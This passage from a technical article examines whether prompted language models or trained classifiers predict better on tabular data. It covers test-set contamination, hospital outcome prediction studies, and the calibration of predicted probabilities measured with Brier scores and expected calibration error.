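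But Claude could also have passed by guessing. According to the prompt, labels are whole numbers starting from 0, and "True means class 1 and False means class 0". If every training label in a two-class table is 0, a model could infer that the other label is 1 and give it to any row that looks unlike the training rows. The classes in all four tables are easy to tell apart, so the hidden rows would have looked different.

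Claude evidently didn't guess this way on every table. Several other two-class tables, including a newly generated one, contained the same clue, and the researchers did not flag them. In those tables, however, the classes overlap or touch, so the hidden rows would have looked more familiar. Iris is better evidence of recognition, because two of its three species overlap slightly and a model that was only guessing would probably mistake some hidden flowers for the similar species. Even so, Claude might have recognised the dataset and known the typical size of each species without having memorised individual flowers.

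Researchers could separate these explanations by repeating the test on newly generated tables whose classes are as far apart as the iris species. If Claude still named the missing class, guessing would be enough to pass the test. Researchers could also shift and rescale every column of iris, which would make the measurements hard to recognise but leave the species just as distinct.

Failing the test doesn't show that a table is new to the model, because the model might use the labels in the prompt. Some of the 11 tables that Garnelo and Czarnecki kept could therefore be contaminated. Contamination would only have helped Claude, so it doesn't weaken their finding that Claude did poorly.

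### When the trained model falls too

TabLens provides evidence that contamination has little effect. Grushina and colleagues compared its 24 classic tables with eight published after October 2024. The language models had no labelled examples, and TabPFN-3 Plus had 16. These are the AUROCs in the paper's breakdown by age:

| Model | Classic tables | New tables | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.731 | 0.664 | 0.067 |
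| GLM-4.7 Flash | 0.667 | 0.607 | 0.060 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.699 | 0.657 | 0.042 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.689 | 0.657 | 0.032 |
| TabPFN-3 Plus | 0.736 | 0.693 | 0.043 |

TabPFN-3 Plus learned from artificial tables and the 16 examples, so online text about the classic tables could not have raised its score. Its drop suggests that the new tables are harder. In the paper's text the drop is larger, from 0.772 to 0.695. The result for GLM-4.7 Flash supports the same conclusion, because its score fell about as much as GPT-4o-mini's even though it is recent enough that the eight "new" tables could have been in its training text.

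Eight tables are too few to rule out a small effect. AUROC varied by about 0.15 from table to table, so an average over eight has a standard error of about 0.05. The researchers also reversed AUROCs below 0.5, which could hide part of the language models' drop on the new tables.

Grushina and colleagues also tested whether the models could recognise each table and fill in missing cells. The test flagged only two of the 24 classic tables as likely leaks. That is surprisingly few for a collection that includes Adult and Diabetes, but the models were much smaller than GPT-4, and larger models tend to memorise more. Like the completion tests of Bordt and colleagues, this test can miss memorised rows. The result is reassuring about GPT-4o-mini and the small Qwen models, but much less so about the large models of late 2026.

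### Searching the training text

When the training text is public, researchers can search it for the test rows. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (Gorla and Puduppully, 2026) reports such a search for Tabula-8B, a version of Llama 3 fine-tuned on about four million tables. Tabula-8B is a specialised model rather than a prompted general one, but its training text shows how test tables end up in training data.

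One test table, about women's employment in the US, has 753 rows, all of which were in the training text with their labels, although some column names were slightly different. Tabula-8B's accuracy on this table was 99.6%. In another task, the model had to name the weekday of an exercise session from its date. None of the sessions checked was in the training text, but one test date appeared beside the word "Tuesday" 844 times in unrelated tables. Removing duplicate rows from the training text would not prevent this kind of leak.

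Eight of Tabula-8B's ten best results were on tables with some form of contamination. Gorla and Puduppully checked for contamination only in tables on which the model did well, so it is unclear whether it was less common in the other tables. Some of these tasks were also easy without memorisation. In several, the model had to predict the range of a share's closing price from columns that included the adjusted closing price, which is often the same number.

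Another problem was the lack of a simple baseline. On a table about strokes, Tabula-8B's accuracy was 94.9%, the same as always predicting "no stroke". On 65 of 165 tables, it did no better than always predicting the most common class. Its median advantage over that baseline was 2.5 percentage points on two-class tasks and slightly negative on tasks with several named classes.

The researchers also fine-tuned the same Llama model on general instructions without any tables. They report that its classification accuracy was 58.6%, recovering 92.2% of Tabula-8B's 63.5%. But always predicting the most common class would get 57.0%, or about 90% of Tabula-8B's accuracy. The model trained without tables gained 1.6 points over that baseline, about a quarter of Tabula-8B's 6.5-point gain. Fine-tuning on tables did improve accuracy, although contaminated tables account for much of the difference.

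### Knowing a subject and remembering a table

A language model can score higher on an old table because it has memorised the answers or because it has learned relevant facts from medical texts, such as that high blood sugar is a sign of diabetes. Only the medical knowledge helps with new patients. Comparing scores on old and new tables cannot fully separate the two effects, because the new tables may also cover subjects that people have written less about.

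A model may also have learned the patterns in a dataset without memorising its rows. Bordt and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to invent rows for the California housing table, giving it only the dataset's name and columns. The relationships between columns in the invented rows matched those in the real table, though the rows were not copies. Such a model could predict well on that table but might do worse on data from a state with a different housing market.

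Comparing an old table with a newer one on the same subject gives better evidence of whether a model relies on memorised rows. The prediction task in ACS Income, which uses a 2022 survey, is much the same as in Adult. GPT-4 was 78% accurate on ACS Income and 81% accurate on Adult, and rewording made little difference to either result. The share of high earners may differ between the tables, so the three-point gap isn't a clean measure of recall. Still, GPT-4's performance on Adult probably came more from what it had learned about income than from memorised rows.

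Contamination makes the language model's error, e, look too low, so the crossovers from public tables are more likely to be too high than too low. The correction seems small for the models in TabLens but could be large for a big model on a well-known table. A lender can avoid the problem by testing both methods on its own past loans, if it has never published them.

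## Predicting patient outcomes from hospital records

Hospitals keep patients' ages, laboratory results and vital signs in tables, and later find out whether each patient died, how long they stayed and whether they came back. Researchers can hide a known outcome and have both kinds of model predict it. The comparison also matters in practice because a hospital facing a new or rare disease may have only a few dozen past patients to train a classifier on, while general language models have already learned a lot about illness from medical text.

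Most patient records are private, so contamination is less likely than with Titanic or Adult, but the risk still differs between datasets. MIMIC-IV, a large collection of anonymised records from a Boston hospital, is open only to researchers who apply for access. The records of 485 COVID-19 patients from Tongji Hospital in Wuhan (TJH) are public on GitHub.

### Ten labelled patients against none

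*ClinicRealm* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, April 2026) compared 15 language models with 11 trained classifiers on both datasets. For MIMIC-IV, the models received repeated measurements of 17 variables, such as heart rate and responsiveness. The researchers trained each classifier twice, once on all 8,750 training patients and once on only ten, five of whom had died. The language models received no outcomes. All the models scored the same 200 test patients, 17 of whom had died.

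Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in the preprint of *ClinicRealm*, report these AUROCs:

| Model | Labelled patients | MIMIC-IV, death | MIMIC-IV, readmission | TJH, death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 0 | 0.770 | 0.592 | 0.968 |
| GPT-4o, prompt with an example | 0 | 0.860 | 0.627 | 0.957 |
| AdaCare | 10 | 0.800 | 0.644 | 0.771 |
| CatBoost | 10 | 0.622 | 0.523 | 0.994 |
| XGBoost | 10 | 0.558 | 0.564 | 0.627 |
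| AdaCare | all | 0.943 | 0.823 | 0.990 |
| CatBoost | all | 0.712 | 0.618 | 0.992 |
| XGBoost | all | 0.646 | 0.642 | 0.981 |

AdaCare is a neural network for sequences of hospital measurements. It predicted deaths in the MIMIC-IV dataset better than the other models trained on ten patients, but GPT-4o beat it by 0.06. When AdaCare was trained on all the training patients, it beat GPT-4o by 0.08.

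GPT-4o's lead over the ten-patient models is uncertain. With only 17 deaths, the standard deviations of the two scores are about 0.04 and 0.06, as large as the gap. The 0.860 is also the highest of 18 results in the preprint, from nine language models with two prompts each, and the highest of many noisy results is usually partly due to luck. The same applies to AdaCare's score, the highest of 11. The number of labels also slightly understates the work required, because about 8% of the MIMIC-IV patients died, so a hospital would have to go through about 60 records to find five deaths.

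On the TJH data, CatBoost reached 0.994 after training on ten patients and did no better with all 140. XGBoost, which also uses boosted trees, reached only 0.627 with ten patients. The difference may come from library settings, which caused LightGBM's failures in Huertas's tests.

The results for fully trained trees on MIMIC-IV look too low. AdaCare and six other neural networks scored between 0.918 and 0.943, while CatBoost scored 0.712 and a single decision tree 0.518. Different kinds of trained models usually score much closer together, as the TabBioMed comparison of 94 biomedical datasets found. The trees in *ClinicRealm* may have received the repeated measurements in a form that hid most of the useful information. GPT-4o beat the fully trained CatBoost and XGBoost, but this is weak evidence that it can beat trees trained on well-prepared data.

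The models also predicted how many more days each TJH patient would stay in hospital. GPT-4o was wrong by 14.6 days on average with the basic prompt and by 17.9 with the longer one, although the average stay was 7.1 days. CatBoost was wrong by 4.1 days after training on ten patients. Ten patients are enough to show roughly how long people stay in a particular hospital, and GPT-4o could not get this from general medical knowledge.

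### The example in the prompt

Zhu and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's best result to "in-context learning". In the journal article, an improved prompt with units and normal ranges scored 0.762, and adding in-context learning raised this to 0.860. The term usually means that the prompt contains labelled examples. If it does here, the comparison with models trained on ten patients would be less one-sided than it looks.

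However, the prompt in the preprint contains no real outcomes. It describes one 52-year-old woman who is awake and obeys commands, but leaves out most of her other measurements and whether she survived. A short piece of reasoning then concludes that her risk is fairly low, and the answer "0.3" follows. The prompt therefore showed GPT-4o how to lay out an answer, but gave it no information about which patients die in this hospital. By the definitions used so far, this is a zero-shot prompt.

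It is hard to explain why such an example would add 0.10 to AUROC. It might have led GPT-4o to use more of the range between 0 and 1, leaving fewer ties. But in the preprint, the longer prompt raised the MIMIC-IV mortality score for four of the nine language models and lowered it for the other five, so chance probably accounts for part of GPT-4o's gain.

### Records that include the outcome

The mortality task in *ClinicRealm* is easier than the one doctors face. The models received measurements from the whole stay, up to discharge or death, so a dying patient's last values could come from their final hours, and a hospital would want a warning much earlier than that.

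The same problem is worse in clinical notes such as discharge summaries, which doctors write after the outcome is known. Zhu and colleagues gave language models the discharge summaries of MIMIC-IV patients, and DeepSeek-V3.1 reached an AUROC of 0.979 for death and GPT-5 reached 0.976. The researchers had deleted words such as "deceased", but a summary can still reveal a death by describing, for example, a move to palliative care. They acknowledge this and call the task document classification.

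They also ran a fairer test, using notes from the first 24 hours of admission in MIMIC-III, an older collection from the same hospital. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.908 and GPT-5 0.898, against 0.880 for GatorTron, a smaller language model for clinical text that the researchers fine-tuned on labelled notes. Only 20 of the 200 test patients died, so the standard error on each score is about 0.05, and the order could easily be different in another sample.

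The prompted models could also read more of each patient's notes, up to 8,192 tokens, while the researchers cut the fine-tuned models' input to 512. GatorTron, however, had the advantage of being pretrained on MIMIC-III notes. The result shows that prompted models can forecast well from early notes without any labels, but not that they would beat a fine-tuned model given the same text.

GPT-5 predicted worse from the measurements and discharge summary together than from the summary alone. Its AUROC for death was 0.813 with the measurements, 0.976 with the summary and 0.920 with both. Readmission, which unlike death always comes after the summary is written, followed the same pattern, at 0.657, 0.863 and 0.738. The doctor writing the summary has already picked out what matters from the measurements, and adding the raw numbers seems to have made the model use the summary less effectively.

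### How the prompt changes the number of alarms

Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models*, avoided the problem of late measurements by using 18 variables recorded when patients with brain haemorrhages were admitted to intensive care in three hospitals. The variables included pupil reflexes, muscle strength and the three parts of the Glasgow Coma Scale, which rates how a patient opens their eyes, speaks and moves. An XGBoost model they had trained earlier on 1,016 patients predicted deaths among another 435, of whom 86 died. In March 2026, they gave GPT-5.3 Instant the same 18 variables and asked for a probability of death, using four prompts.

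Sensitivity is another name for recall, and specificity is the share of survivors that a model correctly leaves unflagged. The table gives both at a threshold of 50%, and again at a threshold that the researchers chose for each method to balance the two:

| Method | AUROC | Sensitivity at 50% | Specificity at 50% | Balanced threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.913 | 58% | 95% | 16% | 83% | 83% |
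| GPT, no examples | 0.874 | 97% | 56% | 86% | 76% | 76% |
| GPT, examples | 0.861 | 99% | 38% | 86% | 76% | 76% |
| GPT, reasoning first | 0.868 | 90% | 65% | 88% | 76% | 75% |
| GPT, examples and reasoning | 0.864 | 90% | 67% | 74% | 74% | 76% |

At the 50% threshold, GPT prompted with examples alone flagged 85 of the 86 patients who died, but also about 216 of the 349 who survived. When the prompt also asked for reasoning, GPT flagged 77 of those who died and about 115 survivors, so the number of false alarms fell by almost half.

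Changing the prompt mostly moved the scores up or down together and hardly changed the ranking of patients. All four AUROCs lie within 0.013 of each other, and the four prompts perform almost identically at the balanced thresholds. A hospital could correct for the shift by choosing a different threshold, but it would need patients with known outcomes to find the right threshold, even though the prompt itself needs none.

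The choice of examples probably contributed to the false alarms. Every example patient in the prompt had died, so the model had no survivors to compare them with, as Kuo and colleagues point out. Their experiment didn't test a balanced set of examples, so the small drop in AUROC from 0.874 to 0.861 is not good evidence that examples are useless.

Another limitation is that the study ran each prompt once, in the ChatGPT web interface, with all 435 patients in a single batch. ChatGPT can write and run code on a table, so some of the probabilities may have come from a formula it applied to every row. Asking about one patient at a time could give different results.

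The researchers also asked GPT to rank the 18 variables by importance. It ranked the motor score from the coma scale near the top, while XGBoost made little use of it. GPT may still have been right, because the motor score overlaps with eye opening and limb strength, and a tree model that already uses one of several overlapping variables gains little from the others.

*ClinicRealm* shows signs of the same tendency to raise too many alarms. Five clinicians reviewed 100 predictions from its best language models, across both outcomes and both kinds of input. Sixty were false alarms and one was a missed case. In 17 of the 60 false alarms, at least one clinician found that the model's reasoning contradicted the record or included something that wasn't in it. The single missed case is too little evidence for Zhu and colleagues' conclusion that missed cases come from flawed logic.

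### A large gap in COVID-19 deaths

*Large language models versus classical machine learning performance in COVID-19 mortality prediction* (Ghaffarzadeh-Esfahani, Ghaffarzadeh-Esfahani and colleagues, 2025) covers many more patients and reports a much larger gap between the two methods. The researchers collected the records of 9,134 patients from four hospitals, trained seven conventional models on them, and gave eight language models the same data as text, without examples.

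The best conventional models, XGBoost and random forest, had F1 scores of 0.87 in internal validation and 0.83 in external validation, which normally means testing on patients from a different source. The best language model, GPT-4, scored 0.43. Mistral-7b, a small open model, correctly predicted only 1% of deaths.

An F1 score depends on the threshold, so the gap may exaggerate how badly GPT-4 ranked the patients. In the haemorrhage study, GPT-5.3 Instant with examples had an AUROC of 0.861, but its F1 score at the 50% threshold works out at only 0.44 because it raised so many false alarms. The F1 score alone isn't enough to tell whether GPT-4 had a similar problem with the COVID-19 patients or ranked them poorly.

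Ghaffarzadeh-Esfahani and colleagues then fine-tuned Mistral-7b on labelled patients with QLoRA, a low-compute method that trains a small set of added weights. The model's recall rose from 1% to 79%, and its F1 score in external validation was 0.74. Training on labels can evidently fix most of the failure, at least some of which probably came from how readily the model answered "died". The fine-tuned model's F1 score was still 0.09 lower than that of the conventional models.

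### Very small samples

The smallest training sets in these studies are the ten-patient ones in *ClinicRealm*, which contain equal numbers of deaths and survivors. Bigan and Dufour (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning*, tested more realistic samples of 10, 20 or 50 patients, in which the outcome was as common as in the full dataset. They trained five models, including TabPFN and TabICL, on these labelled patients and put the same labelled examples into the prompts of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B.

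They used three datasets published after the two language models' training data ended:

| Outcome to predict | Patients | With the outcome | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death within 30 days from sepsis | 1,205 | 191 | 20 |
| Spread of stomach cancer to the lymph nodes | 462 | 258 | 8 |
| Which of two types of acute leukaemia a patient has | 584 | 72 | 10 |

The researchers repeated each test with nine separate training samples so that the results would not depend on one unusually favorable sample. Each time, they tested on 400 other patients.

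With ten patients, the two language models' average AUROCs ranged from 0.78 to 0.94, and both significantly outperformed all five trained models on all three datasets. With 20 patients, this was still true for sepsis and stomach cancer, but not for leukaemia. With 50, the trained models matched the language models' ten-patient results. This agrees with results on ordinary public tables, where most crossovers lie between 8 and 64 labelled rows.

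The language models' performance also depended less on which patients were sampled. Their AUROC varied 2 to 15 times less from one training sample to the next than that of the trained models. Ten sepsis patients include only one or two deaths, and a classifier that learns from one unusual death can make large errors. A language model can also use knowledge from outside the sample. Its stability also suggests that the ten examples had little influence on its answers. The smallest sample in the study was ten, so it did not show how much the examples added compared with a prompt that had none.

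Bigan and Dufour tested where the language models' advantage came from. They replaced the feature names with codes such as C4, rescaled the values, and removed the units and every reference to medicine. The language models then did no better than the trained classifiers. Removing only the units made no difference. Replacing only the names clearly lowered AUROC for sepsis and leukaemia, but hardly lowered it for stomach cancer, where values such as "T3" still indicated the stage of the tumour.

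The design is careful and the comparison with and without names is convincing. However, both authors work for TinyPred, a Paris company whose name suggests an interest in predictions from small samples, so the study should be repeated independently. The researchers also used the original TabICL instead of its stronger successor, so the trained side of the comparison was slightly out of date.

### Medical knowledge and local habits

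The number of labels a hospital needs depends on the outcome it wants to predict. Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *MedJev*, tested this in October with a decision model of 9 billion parameters that runs on a laptop. They gave it MIMIC-IV records up to a fixed moment, such as 24 hours after admission for deaths, and no labelled examples. They then trained XGBoost and a logistic regression on the words in each record, using between 25 and 1,000 labels, and noted when either caught up. The last column is the approximate number of positive cases that so many labels would contain:

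| Outcome | MedJev, AUROC | XGBoost, up to 1,000 labels | Labels needed to catch up | Positive cases among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admission, predicted two hours after arrival | 0.742 | 0.824 | about 100 | 47 |
| Admission, predicted on arrival | 0.745 | 0.809 | about 200 | 74 |
| Stay of more than seven days | 0.688 | 0.719 | about 200 | 43 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.671 | 0.684 | about 1,000 | 202 |
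| Death in hospital | 0.926 | 0.902 | more than 1,000 | more than 22 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that trained models are better at predicting outcomes that depend on how a hospital operates. This makes sense because only local records can show how it operates. Low blood pressure is dangerous everywhere, and medical texts describe why, but whether an emergency department admits a borderline patient also depends on its rules and free beds.

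Another explanation for the result on deaths is that the trained models saw too few of them. Only about 2% of patients died, so 1,000 labels include about 22 deaths, and the models needed more than 40 positive cases to catch up on every other outcome. At that rate, they would need about 2,000 labels to catch up on deaths. The study had more than 265,000 training admissions available, so its limit of 1,000 labels represents a small hospital or a rare condition rather than what a large hospital could do.

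MedJev's score may also be inflated, because its extra training used notes from the same MIMIC-IV collection. Unless the test patients' notes were excluded, it could have learned how some of their hospital stays ended. Qwen3.5-9B, the model MedJev was built from, is a fairer test because it did not have this extra training. With no labels, it scored 0.899 on predicting deaths, about the same as the 0.902 XGBoost scored with up to 1,000 labels.

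### Why the studies disagree

Other studies have found prompted models clearly worse than trained ones. *GLoC-EHR* (2026) tested Qwen3-1.7B and Llama 3.3 70B on three outcomes from patient records and found that both did far worse than every trained model. Asking them to reason first lowered their AUROC further. Two older studies, *ClinicalBench* (2024) and one by Brown and colleagues at Vanderbilt, also found that trained models did better.

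The age of the language models explains only part of the disagreement. GPT-4 predicted COVID-19 deaths poorly in the 2025 study, and newer models have mostly done better. But in *ClinicRealm*, GPT-5 scored 0.813 on the MIMIC-IV measurements, below GPT-4o's 0.860. Age also can't explain why Llama 3.3 70B did well in Bigan and Dufour's tests and badly in *GLoC-EHR*. Size seems to matter more, at least among small models. Lee and colleagues found that Qwen3.5 scored 0.711 at predicting deaths with 2 billion parameters and 0.899 with 9 billion.

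The number of labels explains more of the difference between these studies. Bigan and Dufour gave the trained models at most 50 patients, and the language models did better with ten. Kuo and colleagues trained XGBoost on 1,016 patients, roughly 200 of whom had died, and it outperformed the language models. *ClinicRealm* reports both results on the same 200 test patients, though its number of deaths was small.

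The form of the record also matters. In the tests where prompting did best, someone had already reduced each patient's record to between 8 and 20 named measurements, most of which a doctor would recognise as signs of how ill the patient is. Kuo and colleagues used 18 such variables, which may be why GPT-5.3 Instant came within 0.04 of XGBoost without any examples. A full hospital record is a long list of tests, drugs and codes, and the model has to identify the relevant ones. Garnelo and Czarnecki found that Claude got worse at combining unnamed columns as their number grew, and long records may cause a similar difficulty even when the entries have names.

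Some outcomes are also hard to predict from any record. For readmission, XGBoost with up to 1,000 labels scored 0.684 and MedJev scored 0.671, a difference well within the margin of error. Whether someone returns to hospital depends partly on their home, their family and whether they take their medicine, and hospital tables contain little about these.

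## Whether the predicted probabilities match what happens

Most of these hospital comparisons use AUROC, which depends on the order of the patients but not on the size of the predicted risks. The size matters when someone uses it to make a decision. For example, a lender might reject every applicant whose predicted risk of default is above 10%. If its model predicted 30% for people who default 8% of the time, the lender would turn away many good borrowers, however well the model ranked them.

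A model is *calibrated* if 20% of the loans it gives a 20% probability of default do default, and the same holds for every other probability it gives. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) points out that calibration is a property of groups of predictions. One repaid loan can't show whether 20% was right for that borrower.

### Ten predictions

Suppose a model has scored ten past loans, and the ones it scored at 14%, 73%, 95% and 99% defaulted. To check its calibration, the lender sorts the loans into five ranges, each 20 percentage points wide. Two of the ranges are empty, and these are the other three:

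| Range | Predictions | Average prediction | Defaulted | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 2%, 5%, 11%, 14% | 8% | 1 of 4 | 25% |
| 60–80% | 66%, 71%, 73% | 70% | 1 of 3 | 33% |
| 80–100% | 88%, 95%, 99% | 94% | 2 of 3 | 67% |

A *reliability curve*, or calibration curve, plots the observed share against the average prediction. For a calibrated model, the points lie on the diagonal. Here the curve is flatter, rising from 25% to 67% while the predictions rise from 8% to 94%. The model is overconfident because its low probabilities are too low and its high ones too high.

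*Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average distance between the curve and the diagonal, weighted by the number of loans in each range. The three gaps are 17, 37 and 27 points, so the ECE is 0.4 × 17 + 0.3 × 37 + 0.3 × 27 = 26 points, or 0.26.

The ECE depends on how the predictions are divided into ranges. With ten ranges instead of five, the ECE of the same predictions is 0.29. With a single range it is 0.12, because the average prediction is 52% and 40% of the loans defaulted. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* adds that ECE tends to be too high when each range holds few predictions. The default share of three loans can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so it cannot equal a prediction of 70% even if the model is perfectly calibrated.

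This badly calibrated model ranks the loans well, scoring the defaulted loan higher in 20 of the 24 pairs, for an AUROC of 0.83. But its Brier score is 0.25, slightly worse than the 0.24 the lender would get by predicting 40% for all ten loans. That constant prediction is perfectly calibrated on these loans, with an ECE of zero, but its AUROC is only 0.5 because it gives every loan the same score.

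### Penalties that reward true probabilities

Trained classifiers get their probabilities from the penalty they minimise. Suppose applicants of a certain kind default with probability q, and the model predicts p for them. The expected Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on the prediction, so the score is lowest only when p equals q. A penalty with this property is a *strictly proper scoring rule*. Log loss, which logistic regression and boosted trees usually minimise, is another.

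Some penalties that seem natural lack the property. If the penalty were the absolute difference between prediction and outcome, and q were 20%, the expected penalty would be 0.2(1 − p) + 0.8p, or 0.2 + 0.6p. The best prediction would be 0%, so training would push the model towards certainty. Rewarding only a correct "yes" or "no" has a similar flaw, because "no" earns the same reward whether the model's probability of default is 1% or 40%.

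Nobody observes q, because each borrower either defaults or repays. The penalty can still be computed from these outcomes, and its average over many loans approaches its expected value. *this-that-model-1.0*, a September 2026 paper about a small language model for fixed-answer questions, relies on the same fact to train with a strictly proper rule estimated from one observed outcome per question. For logistic regression without extra penalties on its weights, minimising log loss also makes the average prediction on the training rows equal to the share of defaults in them.

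*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) separates three claims that are easy to confuse: that the scoring rule rewards true probabilities, that the trained model is calibrated on held-out data, and that it stays calibrated when people use it on different cases. Only the first follows from the mathematics. A boosted model trained on too few loans can still be overconfident about new applicants, and any model's calibration will worsen if the economy changes and more borrowers default.

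### Two hospital datasets

A prompted language model has not been fitted to the lender's or the hospital's own outcomes. Brown and colleagues measured the effect of this in 2025, using GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and CatBoost on two datasets. In the first, 28,880 records from Vanderbilt's hospital, the models predicted whether a patient would go home within 24 hours. In the second, 393,576 records from MIMIC-IV, they predicted transfer to intensive care within 24 hours from information available at emergency department triage, such as vital signs, age and the number of earlier stays.

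CatBoost ran with default settings and ten-fold cross-validation. The researchers gave the language models 1,500 randomly chosen rows from each dataset and asked for a prediction and its likelihood. A second version of the prompt added five similar patients with their outcomes.

| Method | Discharge, AUROC | Discharge, Brier | Intensive care, AUROC | Intensive care, Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.537 | 0.384 | 0.517 | 0.060 |
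| GPT-3.5, retrieved examples | 0.512 | 0.477 | 0.608 | 0.078 |
| GPT-4 | 0.629 | 0.251 | 0.602 | 0.219 |
| GPT-4, retrieved examples | 0.638 | 0.246 | 0.610 | 0.152 |
| CatBoost | 0.847 | 0.134 | 0.894 | 0.042 |

CatBoost scored best on every measure. Its reliability curve lay almost exactly on the diagonal, while the curves of both language models were far from it.

On the discharge task, predicting 50% for every patient would give a Brier score of exactly 0.25, whatever the outcomes. GPT-4 did no better than that without examples and only slightly better with them, and GPT-3.5 did much worse.

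In the intensive care results, GPT-3.5 has a good Brier score because the outcome is rare. Its score of 0.060 is close to CatBoost's and far below GPT-4's 0.219, but it ranked the patients almost at random. Always predicting the base rate p gives an expected Brier score of p(1 − p), which is tiny when p is small.

The article's main text does not give the base rate, but it can be estimated from the scores. CatBoost presumably beat the constant prediction, so p(1 − p) should be above 0.042. GPT-3.5 could barely tell patients apart and so could hardly have beaten the constant prediction, which means p(1 − p) should be at most about 0.060. This suggests a base rate of roughly 4% to 6%. At 5%, as with the lender's 1,000 loans, answering 0% for everyone would score 0.05. GPT-3.5 was probably giving nearly every patient a very low probability, which would be close to right for most patients but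 useless for deciding who needs a bed.

GPT-4's Brier score of 0.219 is what a constant prediction of about 46% would score at that base rate. GPT-4 ranked patients by risk slightly better than GPT-3.5 did, but greatly overestimated their risks. The retrieved examples lowered its Brier score to 0.152, equivalent to a constant prediction of 37%, but hardly changed its ranking. For GPT-3.5, they raised AUROC from 0.517 to 0.608 but made the Brier score worse. Brown and colleagues interpret the Brier score as a measure of calibration, with 0 as perfect, but these results show that this can be misleading.

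Some details of the study's setup put the language models at a disadvantage. The discharge task used the 15 audit-log features that were most important in preliminary CatBoost runs. These features describe how staff used the electronic record, so medical knowledge is little help in interpreting them. Missing numbers appeared as −1, which a tree can learn to treat as "missing" but a language model might mistake for a measurement. The article also describes the requested number in two ways, as the likelihood that the prediction is correct and as the probability of the event. If GPT-4 sometimes gave the first and the researchers used it as the second, they would have counted a confident "no" as a high risk.

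The small differences in the table may be due to chance. The paper's interval for GPT-4's AUROC on intensive care runs from 0.592 to 0.612, which is too narrow for 1,500 patients with about 75 transfers. Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a standard error of about 0.035, or an interval from 0.53 to 0.67. The published intervals seem to describe the uncertainty of the average over 30 resamples rather than that of the score itself. The gap to CatBoost is far too large for the wider interval to matter, but the gain of 0.008 from retrieved examples is too small to be evidence that they help.

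### Token probabilities on census data

A lender could also read the probability the model assigns to the answer token instead of asking it to state a probability. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, tested both methods with 17 language models. The main task was to predict from ten census features whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. For the token method, the prompt offered two options, A and B, and the researchers averaged the results over both orders. For the stated method, the prompt asked for a probability between 0 and 1. They tested on 160,000 people and trained logistic regression and XGBoost on another 1.5 million.

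| Model | Token, ECE | Token, Brier | Token, AUROC | Stated, ECE | Stated, Brier | Stated, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3 70B, base | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3 70B, instruction-tuned | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.84 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, base | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.83 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.81 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, instruction-tuned | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.84 |

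XGBoost had an AUROC of 0.90, a Brier score of 0.13 and an ECE that rounded to zero. Logistic regression had an ECE of 0.03 but an AUROC of only 0.79, so most of the language models ranked people better than it did without seeing any labels. About 37% of the people earned more than $50,000, judging by the accuracy of two small Gemma models that put everyone in that group. Always predicting 37% would give a Brier score of 0.23, but eight of the 17 language models did worse than that with token probabilities, including GPT-4o mini, despite its AUROC of 0.85.

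Base and instruction-tuned models erred in opposite directions. *Base models*, which have only learned to continue text, gave nearly everyone a probability close to 0.5, and so understated how predictive the features were. *Instruction-tuned models*, which have had further training to answer requests, often gave probabilities near 0 or 1. The two versions of Llama 3 70B ranked people equally well, but the base version was underconfident by 0.07 on average and the instruction-tuned version was overconfident by 0.22.

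A good forecaster should be less certain when it has less information. Cruz and colleagues tested this on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mixtral 8x7B, starting with two features, place of birth and race, and adding two more at a time. Both versions were less certain with fewer features. But the instruction-tuned version spread its probabilities far more widely than the base version at every stage, so its certainty came partly from the way it answers questions, regardless of the evidence.

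Asking for a number improved the ECE of eight of the nine instruction-tuned models on this task, usually with a small loss in AUROC. GPT-4o mini's ECE fell from 0.24 to 0.05, the lowest of any language model in the test. No model was the best calibrated on all five census tasks tested, so good calibration on incomes is only weak evidence of good calibration on loans.

An average over the whole population can also hide errors for particular groups. The instruction-tuned Mixtral 8x22B gave Black people scores about 0.17 lower on average than it gave Asian people with the same true chance of a high income. A lender that applied one threshold to such scores would in effect hold Black applicants to a stricter standard. The difference was much smaller for most of the other models and reversed for some base models.

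### Newer models

Later models still give poor probabilities in some settings, and the direction of the error varies. In the brain haemorrhage study by Kuo and colleagues, GPT-5.3 Instant, prompted without examples, put the risk of death at 50% or more for about 237 of the 435 patients. Those probabilities alone imply more than 118 deaths, but only 86 patients died. On Visa's card transactions, GPT-6 Astra's scores average about 0.11, close to the true rate of one in ten, although most of the individual probabilities could still be wrong.

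Stated probabilities also seem to be a weak guide to how stable a model's answers are. Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of measuring current language models' confidence, and stated confidence was the worst at predicting which answers would change when the researchers rewrote the table. This is consistent with the census results, because stated probabilities can match the overall frequencies quite well and still be too coarse to separate stable answers from unstable ones.

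Part of the trouble probably comes from how developers train these models. Much recent training uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards the model whenever a program confirms that its answer is correct. This reward is not a proper scoring rule, so it does not encourage the model to express doubt. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) examined calibration after this kind of training and after ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and proposed a version of reinforcement learning that accounts for calibration.

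### Decision models

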